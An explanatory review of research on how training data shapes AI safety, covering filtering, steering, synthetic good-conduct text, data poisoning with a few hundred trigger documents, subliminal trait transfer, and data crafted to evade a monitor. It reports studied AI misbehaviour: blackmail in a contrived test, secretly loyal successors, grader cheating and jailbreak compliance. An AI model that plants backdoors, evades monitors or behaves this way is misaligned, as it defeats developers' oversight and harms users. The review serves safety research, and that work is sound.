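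O'Brien and colleagues report that by August 2025, companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had said they filtered harmful content from pretraining data but had not given precise details. Such a statement could refer to removing abusive text or to removing papers on virology. OpenAI's description of its open-weight models is more specific than most, but outsiders cannot use it to measure what the filters achieved.

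Outsiders can more easily see when a company gives vetted users separate access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences, lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards. This resembles the second half of O'Brien's proposal, but a company can restrict access to one model without filtering the training data for its others.

The missing details matter most when a developer cites filtering as a reason to release a model's weights. Maiwald and colleagues could measure how hard it was to undo their filters because they had also trained an unfiltered version of each model. Outsiders have no unfiltered version of a commercial model to compare against, so they can fine-tune the model and see its scores rise, but they cannot tell how much the filter had removed.

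## Shaping a model's conduct through its training text

Removing documents can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but the benefit of removing examples of bad conduct is less clear. A model trained on less abusive text produces less of it by default, but Li, Chen and colleagues found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that such a model may be harder to steer away from abuse.

### When toxic text helps

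Li and colleagues trained small OLMo models, with 1 billion parameters each, on C4, the filtered web text that Google used for T5. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up 0% to 25% of each model's training data. Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a test that includes hostile statements about 13 demographic groups. An automated rater scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

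| Method of reducing toxicity | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without any intervention, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the C4 model. With every method of reducing toxicity, it became the less toxic of the two, although fine-tuning on example answers had little effect on either.

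Steering alters the model's internal activity as it writes. A probe first finds the direction in that activity that separates toxic from harmless text. Software then pushes the activity away from toxicity in 30 of the network's attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another. Strong steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. But the 4chan model needed only weak steering to become less toxic than the strongly steered C4 model, so it lost less of its general ability. Training data with a 10% share of 4chan worked best. With more, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered C4 model.

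Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model needs a clear internal representation of a harm before anyone can suppress it. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts overlap, and rare ones may overlap most. Li and colleagues call this entanglement. If v_i is the direction that represents concept i, as a vector of length 1, then:

entanglement of i = the largest |v_i · v_j| for any other concept j

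Entanglement measures how much a concept overlaps with others inside a model, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, developers can change the concept without affecting any other, while at 1 it lies along the same line as another concept. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. As the researchers added examples of the rare concepts, their entanglement fell towards the average for the rest. By this account, steering works badly on a model that has seen little toxic text because it also disturbs unrelated concepts.

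The OLMo models provide less direct evidence. Probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in a model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the C4 model, and more of its attention heads yielded especially accurate probes. This fits the explanation, but probe accuracy measures how well a model represents toxicity, not how much that representation overlaps with others.

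The benefit also depends on someone steering or prompting the model after training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can turn off the steering or delete the prompt, and would then have the more toxic of the two models. The 4chan data made little difference against deliberate attacks. Optimised strings of text got harmful answers to 80% of requests from the C4 model and 82% from the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these figures to 46% and 38.5%, but the test had only 200 requests, so the gap between them could be due to chance.

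### Rewriting, refusing and labelling

Developers can also discard a harmful document but keep the information in it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of doing this on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers each scored every document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). The researchers used the higher score, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

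For documents with scores from 1 to 3, a language model rewrote the text to explain the harm. One original was a web page about a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota in 1920. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how it was connected to racism.

The researchers turned documents scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and gives a reason. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations to vary the examples. They then had a language model rewrite these conversations as articles of moral education, so that the same lessons also appeared outside dialogue.

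Finally, they inserted a special warning tag at random points in harmful passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length. From these tags, the model learns to predict when text is becoming harmful. A method called SafeBeam uses those predictions when the model writes. At each step, it compares possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to a warning tag, and keeps the most probable of the others.

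Before post-training, an ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the model with all these changes. Post-training with examples of refusal brought both rates close to zero, but the difference reappeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, which weakened their refusals.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after maths fine-tuning |
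|---|---|
| All documents | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added as well | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues found that a model trained on only the safest documents was less safe than one trained on everything. They suggest that a model that has never seen harmful patterns does not learn how to respond to them. However, their filter removed every document with a score above 0, so the result is little evidence about filters that remove only the worst material. A model can also still learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered from its training data, as Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models did with medicine.

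When the researchers introduced warning tags only in post-training, the model answered about 30% of harmful requests after the maths problems, nearly four times as many as when they introduced the tags in pretraining. The changes did not noticeably reduce the model's performance on standard tests or increase its refusals of 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful.

Maths problems only test for accidental damage. *Beyond Safe Data* describes a test of deliberate damage, in which researchers fine-tuned the finished model on harmful requests with harmful answers. The model then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, and with more than 60% even when the researchers used SafeBeam.

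### When to introduce the new text

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports a follow-up by several of the same researchers. They used the same rewritten documents, refusals and tags, and trained each model on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained on this material from the start. Three others were trained only on safe documents, one for the first 20% of pretraining, one for the first 60% and one throughout.

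With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before post-training, and the model with only safe documents was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths problems, starting at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best, perhaps because this gave the model longer to associate the warning tag with harmful text. An early start did not harm general ability. The model that saw the new material throughout averaged 37.2% on seven standard tests, against 36.1% for the model that never saw it.

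Starting earlier also meant using more safety material, so the experiment changed both the timing and the amount. The researchers point out that more material did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing matters too, but they could not fully separate the two effects.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) varied when they trained models on values-related text, but kept the amount constant. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the model, and had another language model add first-person comments of about 53 tokens to about 10% of documents, evaluating each document against the constitution. They trained one model with 3 billion parameters on the comments throughout pretraining on 500 billion tokens, and another on the same comments only in midtraining.

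The early comments had more effect on the model's values. Given moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, the model with early comments put truthfulness and justice first, while the model with late comments favoured learning and creativity, as did the models with no comments. The model with early comments also chose the risky option less often than the one with late comments, by about 4 percentage points in smaller models with less training and 19 points in the larger ones. However, the late comments worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks.

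So a developer who mainly wants refusals may be able to wait until midtraining, while one who wants to change a model's priorities may have to start earlier. The evidence for starting earlier comes from one set of comments and from small models. The benefits also shrank when post-training used answers that did not match the character in the comments. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training has to connect the chatbot to that character, because pretraining only makes the character one of many that the model can imitate.

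### Unsafe conduct learned from safe data

Even if a filter removed every harmful document, a model could still work out harmful answers from harmless facts. This is hard to study with web text because nobody knows everything the model has read. *Beyond Safe Data* therefore uses a small invented world of drugs and their effects.

In this world, it is acceptable to say that drug B causes heart failure, since a patient may need to know, and to say which drug lowers blood pressure. The only kind of statement that counts as harmful is naming a drug when asked for one that causes heart failure, even though that answer is the first fact in reverse.

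The researchers trained small models from scratch on different versions of the data and taught them all to refuse harmful requests. They then attacked the models in two ways. One was prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first word or so of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The other was fine-tuning on harmless data.

A model trained on data with every harmful statement removed still gave harmful answers in 30.6% of prefilling attacks and 43.2% of cases after fine-tuning. Rewriting those statements as warnings instead led to higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect cut both rates almost to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%.

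This result clearly shows that filtering can fail even when the filter makes no mistakes. But the case is easy for the model, because each harmful answer is one step away from a fact in the training data. Designing a weapon would take many steps, and some of the necessary facts might be missing. The result applies better to conduct than to weapon design, because the harmful version of an act often uses the same knowledge as the harmless version.

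The proposed solution is to teach the model to check its own writing. The researchers divided web documents into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labelled each passage as safe or unsafe. They put the label directly after the passage and followed each unsafe label with a marker that ends the text. A model that has learned this pattern labels its own answer as it writes and stops if the label is "unsafe". In the invented world, this method cut harmful answers to 7.6% in prefilling attacks and 2.2% after fine-tuning, without reducing accuracy on harmless questions.

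They also tested the method on models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For comparison, they trained a model that learned to write labels only in post-training. It recognised 80% of unsafe answers, while the model that had also seen labels in pretraining recognised 91%, with slightly more false alarms. Fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly erased the labelling behaviour in the comparison model but not in the model pretrained with labels, which complied with only 7% of harmful requests afterwards.

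That last figure depends on a company controlling the fine-tuning, for example when customers submit data through a website. The company can mix about 30 safety examples into the customer's data and make every answer begin with a safety label. Without these two precautions, the model complied with 79.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmful examples, and with about 21% after fine-tuning on maths. Someone who has downloaded the weights would take neither precaution, so this method does little for open-weight models.

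### Text about AI systems

All of these methods target harmful text, but a model may also learn how to behave from what people write about AI. The web contains novels about murderous computers, news stories about chatbots that lie, and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. A model that is trained on this text and then told that it is an AI may predict that it should act like the AIs it describes. The researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025, where misalignment means behaving in ways that conflict with what people intend.

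Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models that differed mainly in what they had read about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. There were four main versions:

1. An unfiltered version read whatever the web text happened to contain about AI.
2. A filtered version trained on data from which a blocklist had removed most documents about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining data.
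3. A third version read the unfiltered data plus artificial documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the total.
4. A fourth version read the unfiltered data plus the same share of artificial documents about AI systems that behave well.

To measure conduct, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The bad option usually comes with a plausible reason.

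The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question. They were written as news articles, research papers, lectures and stories. The other 1,503 questions came from the textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect of the training extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The figures for models after post-training come from a test in which the prompt told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

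| Training data | Matched questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before post-training | Matched questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Text about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

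Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The advantage remained after post-training, in which all four models learned from the same 2.15 million conversations and about 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. Without the reassuring prompt, the model with good examples then chose the bad option on 13% of matched questions, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model.

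In the third row, extra text about misbehaving AI made the model slightly worse at first, but after post-training it did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that a model with a clearer idea of bad conduct is easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of training, the model chose the bad option on 42% to 43% of matched questions after post-training, which was worse than the unfiltered model, so training on bad examples is evidently not enough to make a model easier to correct. The model in the third row also improved sharply early in midtraining, although the proportion of bad examples in its training text had not changed, and Tice and colleagues could not explain why.

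Artificial documents about well-behaved AI worked almost as well when added late in training as when included throughout. In one version, the researchers finished midtraining as usual and then trained the model on another billion tokens, half of them from such documents. This model chose the bad option on under 1% of matched questions before post-training and 15% afterwards, without a prompt. The model that had seen ten times as many of these documents throughout training scored 13%, and the one that had seen them only in midtraining scored 24%.

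This seems to conflict with the finding by Minder and colleagues that late comments barely changed a model's values, but the two tests were different. Tice and colleagues tested the same kinds of situation that their added documents covered, while Minder and colleagues used dilemmas that were further from the training text. Late additions may teach a model what to do in familiar situations without changing how it handles others.

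Adding the good examples somewhat reduced general ability. The average score on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers added them throughout, and to 47% when they added them late. Scores on an easy science test fell from 85% to 74%, but scores for following instructions did not change. Since the researchers trained each version only once, some of these differences may be due to chance.

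### How far to trust the results

The unfiltered model's 45% score may reflect confusion as much as any inclination to misbehave. Each question had two options, so a model that chose at random would pick the bad one half the time. So would a model that always picked the first option, because the researchers presented each question in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose by position. Guessing cannot explain the 9% score, but the added text may have taught a confused model the right answer rather than corrected a tendency to misbehave.

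In a multiple-choice test, a model predicts what an AI would do but does not have to act. A model that chooses not to copy itself to another computer in a one-paragraph question might still do so during a real task. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for realistic tests with tools and long tasks.

Another weakness is how closely the documents match the questions. Results on the held-out questions show that the models had not just memorised answers to particular situations, but the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on many of the same subjects, such as deception and the pursuit of power. Fiction with friendly AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, was less closely related to the questions and worked much less well than the targeted documents. The targeted documents also had little effect on tests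 of general personality traits, so what the model learned seems fairly narrow.

Ai2's OLMo 2 is about the same size but was trained without the added documents. With the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the bad option on 8% of matched questions, slightly less often than the model with good examples. Without a prompt, it did so on 17%, compared with 13% for the model with good examples. OLMo 2 was also considerably more capable, averaging 64% on the seven standard tests, so better general training may achieve much of what the added documents did. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the bad option less than 1% of the time, so these questions cannot show whether added text would improve a leading model.

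Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They added artificial documents after pretraining to open models of up to 110 billion parameters. In their invented setting, the model decides which ship to send on a trading run. Some documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others described dispatchers who maximise profit.

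The researchers then fine-tuned the largest model on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, a model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. It had evidently learned from the documents how to interpret ambiguous examples. But when the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter when asked, so questioning the model would not have revealed the change.

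Fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, the same model followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the documents. The advantage shrank when the researchers changed the documents to describe those two rules without showing examples of them in use. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned the task from example answers, but by only 8 points when it learned from rewards.

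These tests are harder than a multiple-choice exam, and they weaken the hope that a model can read about good conduct and then apply it everywhere. But the conditions may also be harsher than in real training, because the rest of the web supports honesty but not a charter for imaginary ships. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that leading companies may use better methods than the public ones available to the study.

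Tice and colleagues found a similar limit in their own models. The effect of the good examples survived further training on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, but not fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Such fine-tuning can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment, and the model with good examples was no more resistant to this than the others. Text that looks harmless can also pass on bad traits, so a developer may not notice such training.

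### Removing bad text, adding good text, or both

For conduct, these experiments favour adding good text over removing bad text. When Tice and colleagues added good examples to the pretraining data, the model made bad choices on 9% of matched questions before post-training, or 4% if they had also removed the usual text about AI. After post-training, with the prompt, the figures were 9% and 7%. This is a small gain given that their blocklist removed more than 9% of the pretraining data, much of it harmless, such as an advertisement for a course on professional networking and a report on a public discussion of military ethics.

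The evidence against filtering is weaker than the evidence for adding text. Filtering lowered the rate of bad choices in Tice and colleagues' experiment, and models trained on 4chan were more toxic until they were corrected. When filtering backfired, either the filters were very strict or the models were small. A developer could reasonably remove the worst abuse, rewrite borderline material and add examples of good conduct, as Maini and colleagues mostly did.

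None of the added text makes post-training unnecessary. The documents about well-behaved AI mostly covered deception and attempts to gain power, whereas the post-training data covered toxic language and dangerous requests. Perhaps because of this mismatch, post-training raised the rate of bad choices from 9% to 13% in the model trained on good examples, when it was tested without a prompt. The experiments by Minder and colleagues and by Baines and colleagues likewise suggest that post-training has to demonstrate the same conduct as the earlier text, or at least not contradict it.

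Adding text near the end of training also avoids one of the main objections to data work, that developers cannot correct a mistake without retraining the whole model. Tice and colleagues spent about $500 generating a billion tokens of artificial documents with commercial models, while training one of their own models from scratch cost about $35,000. A developer could revise such documents and repeat the last stage of training almost as easily as it could repeat post-training.

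Filtering may still be the better choice for text that would help a model misbehave without being caught. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model infer when someone is watching. Such information is closer to dangerous knowledge than to bad conduct, and adding stories about honest AI systems would not remove it.

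## Harmful influence that inspecting the data misses

Data curation relies on a person or a classifier recognising harmful data by looking at it. This mostly works for dangerous knowledge, since a paper on viruses has to mention viruses. But researchers have found several ways that training data can change a model's behaviour even when no single example looks harmful. Some require an attacker, but others can happen by accident when developers train one model on text that another model wrote.

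### A few hundred poisoned documents

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to change what a model learns. Attackers often want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests miss backdoors because they don't include the trigger. Developers take much of their pretraining data from the public web, so anyone who can edit a web page can attempt the attack.

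*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That assumption made large models seem safer, because even 0.1% of a huge collection is a lot of text to plant. In this joint project, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each model's data to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

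The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

The pattern was the same in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the trigger worked, and increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

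Filtering still makes the attack harder. If a filter catches 98% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant about 12,500 to get 250 through. Souly and colleagues also note that the attacker has to choose the documents first, while the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards. But a filter can only catch documents that contain some detectable sign of poisoning. Gibberish is easy to detect, whereas Souly and colleagues cite another 2025 attack that teaches a model a response that never appears in the training data.

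How dangerous this is for real products is unclear, because the study did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, and earlier studies on this are inconclusive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Implanting more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking malicious actions in certain situations, might take more than 250 documents.

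### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and others described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model, for instance, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those lists alone. The student sometimes gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

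A filter can't remove references to cats from this data because it contains none. The teacher seems to pass on its preference through slight tendencies in which numbers it generates.

Cloud and colleagues found that this works only if the teacher and student began as the same model with the same parameters. The usual explanation is that making a model prefer cats changes its parameters slightly, which affects everything it writes, including numbers. When a copy of the original model learns to reproduce those numbers, its parameters move in a similar direction, so it acquires the preference too. Training an unrelated model on the same numbers would move its parameters in some other direction. A developer meets the condition whenever it uses one fine-tuned version of a model to write training data for another version.

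The effect may be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to training a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model. The original experiments found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose the training procedure. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) saw a trait pass to a student when they trained all its parameters, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared as training continued. They also cite a 2025 study in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped the transmission.

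### How clean data can strengthen a poison

Clarke and colleagues found cases where diluting suspicious data with clean data increased its influence, although that last result suggests dilution as a remedy. They instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. They kept only lists of whole numbers in the requested format, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German.

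The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The student trained on this mixture answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

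Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the cause of the trait ambiguous. Every one of them involves both the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael. Training tends to link the trait to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the trait then stays out of sight because ordinary questions don't involve that task. The clean lists show the task without the trait, so the name becomes the better explanation. They express this in a simple statistical model:

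L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples give:

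- No clean examples: L = 3%
- 100,000 clean examples of the same kind (q = 1): L = 76%
- 100,000 unrelated examples (q = 0): L = 3%

The third case matches another of their experiments, in which replacing the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. However, the model does not explain why Gemma 3 4B, another small language model, learned the trait without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

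This effect can occur without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned data consisted of obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. After training on 600 of these, the model answered a user named Michael like someone from the 19th century about 8% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users were given names from the same book that are still in use raised this to 72%, although the automated judge was lenient.

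The result closest to a safety problem was smaller. Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model cheating on tasks, paired with a prompt instructing it only to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes use such prompts in the hope that the model will link the cheating to the instruction and behave well without it. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when given that prompt, compared with 4.3% before this training. When the cheating examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were honest answers to similar tasks, the figure was 15.7% with that prompt and 4.5% with an ordinary one.

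All of this evidence comes from small models and data the researchers designed for the purpose, and the clean examples usually had to resemble the poisoned ones closely. But real training sets often combine similar answers from several sources. A developer could test each source separately, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor by mixing them.

### Why deleting examples often fails

Unwanted traits can also pass between models without anyone planting them. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a 2026 Google DeepMind post, found that most safety-relevant traits of the company's Gemini models came from pretraining combined with fine-tuning on example answers, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. Even so, Engels and Nanda explain in Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) that deleting the examples that show a bad trait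 often works surprisingly badly.

They studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash had and the open model Olmo 3 did not. Gemini expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong. It expressed doubt that the year was 2026 when asked to summarise recent documents. It also used blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

To find the cause, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only which model had written the answers. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a related model, but not with Olmo's original answers, which other companies' models had written, or with answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The distress fell when the prompts changed, regardless of which model wrote the answers, so it probably has a different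 cause.

They then looked for the examples responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved role-play. The researchers compared two ways of dealing with these examples while keeping Gemini's answers to everything else:

| Change to the training data | Effect on the trait |
|---|---|
| Delete the examples that mention dates | Date confusion hardly changed |
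| Replace Gemini's answers to them with Olmo's | Date confusion disappeared |
| Delete the role-play examples | Blackmail hardly changed |
| Replace Gemini's answers to them with Olmo's | Blackmail disappeared |

One explanation is that after the examples about dates are deleted, the student has to work out how to treat dates from everything else it has learned. The remaining answers still come from a teacher that is confused about dates. They may contain mild signs of that confusion that no filter catches, or they may lead the student to imitate the teacher's character as a whole. A replacement answer shows the student what to do instead. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that adding text about well-behaved AI changed a model more than removing text about AI did.

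Subliminal learning in the strict sense probably wasn't responsible, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had different starting points. The student also didn't simply copy the teacher, since it was less confused about dates but more prone to blackmail.

The post is an informal report on one family of models, and filtering can work. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites work by Xiao and Aranguri in which filtering realistic post-training data effectively reduced misalignment. They chose what to delete with data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that harmful examples vary in how much misalignment they cause, and that the worst ones differ from model to model, so a list of bad examples compiled with one model may not work well for another. Engels and Nanda add that attribution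 suits behaviours that depend on a few examples. If any large enough part of the data can produce the trait, removing a few examples will have no effect.

### Data written to pass a screen

Developers screen their fine-tuning data with automated monitors. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by putting the bad behaviour into fiction and role-play.

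A model may learn from a story's villain, but a monitor that rejected every story with a villain would discard a lot of harmless writing. In the Gemini experiments, role-play examples accounted for much of the blackmail, although nobody had designed them to do harm.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker by giving it the monitor to practise on, which an outside attacker would not normally have. The experiment shows that such data exists, but not how often it occurs by accident or whether it would affect a large model. The monitor is only one of several defences at Anthropic, and developers can use the successful examples to train better ones.

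### Checking who or what produced the data

In each of these experiments on model-written data, knowing where an example came from was more useful than reading it. Michael's number lists look like any others, but a model instructed to speak German wrote them. In the Gemini experiments, the same prompts produced a student with or without the trait, depending on which model had answered them. A reader judging the answers one at a time would have had little reason to prefer either set.

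For model-written data, a provenance record should therefore name the exact model, its starting point, the instructions it was given, and any bad behaviour that tests had found. A developer could then choose a teacher without the trait, or replace all of a bad teacher's answers instead of deleting only the worst ones. A teacher with a different starting point should prevent strict subliminal learning, but the Gemini results show that it does not stop every kind of transfer.

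This information belongs in a log, not in the text the model reads. If every answer from one source carries the same tag or template, that feature could become a trigger, as the name Michael did. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing sources, though they have not tested this.

Provenance records are less useful against text planted in a reputable source. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. The records also don't help if the teacher model has a trait that nobody has noticed.

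Content filters remain the right tool for dangerous knowledge, with one possible exception. Clarke and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which subliminal learning passed on learned capabilities as well as preferences. If that extends to specialist knowledge, a developer who filters biology out of a model's pretraining data should be careful about fine-tuning the model on answers from a version trained with the biology included, even if those answers are about other subjects.

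### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Another approach is to estimate a dataset's overall effect before training on it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test of more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a given behaviour clearly more common.

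Leading language models did poorly when simply shown examples from the data and asked. Their scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. (The score is the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen case that went wrong as riskier than one that didn't.)

A more structured method scored 0.80. One language model investigates the whole dataset and writes a report on any corrupting patterns. Another rates how consistently the data encourages the behaviour in question and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often the behaviour appeared after other fine-tuning runs and how often the model already shows it. The researchers fitted the formula only to weaker models, then tested the method on held-out datasets and on the five most capable models.

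A score of 0.80 is too low for a developer to rely on the forecasts alone. The method was right 69.7% of the time on a test set where half the cases went wrong, but only about 22% went wrong in the original test set. At that lower rate, if the method is equally accurate on cases that go wrong and cases that don't, 100 forecasts would correctly flag 15 bad cases, miss seven, and raise 24 false alarms.

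Chen, Lee and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which of 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations to delete, all of which had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. On multiple-choice tests, all four models trained on the remaining data showed less added misalignment than models trained on all of it. The results were mixed when the researchers compared this method with deleting the same number of conversations at random. An audit of one model in open-ended conversations found only a small advantage, which could have been due to chance.

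The method also depends on a language model reading the data, so it would probably miss a trait hidden in lists of numbers. Techniques that use a model's internal activity might be better at detecting such traits. Chen, Lee and colleagues describe one that condenses a dataset into an average pattern of activity, then inserts that pattern into the untrained model to see how the model's behaviour changes. Only the developer can do this with a closed model.

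A trial run is the most direct way to forecast how data will affect a model. To catch the effects described here, the developer would have to fine-tune a copy of the actual model, because subliminal learning depends on the model that training starts from. The run would also have to use the full data mixture, because a poison may do nothing on its own. This is practical for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining.

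### Testing the finished model

Behavioural tests can catch traits that every inspection of the data missed, because they don't require anyone to know which data caused the problem. Engels and Nanda discovered that filtering had failed when they measured what each model did after training. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that carry out such audits automatically and uncovered hidden goals in trained models.

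Backdoors are harder to find, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never use it. Trying a prompt similar to the trigger can help. When Clarke and colleagues gave a prompt that only resembled the original one to the model trained partly on cheating, 9.5% of its answers were misaligned, about twice the rate with an ordinary prompt. But in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, models mostly behaved normally when they saw a phrase similar to the trigger.

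Audits can miss serious problems even without a hidden trigger. In its September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that its testing before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests aimed directly at that behaviour.

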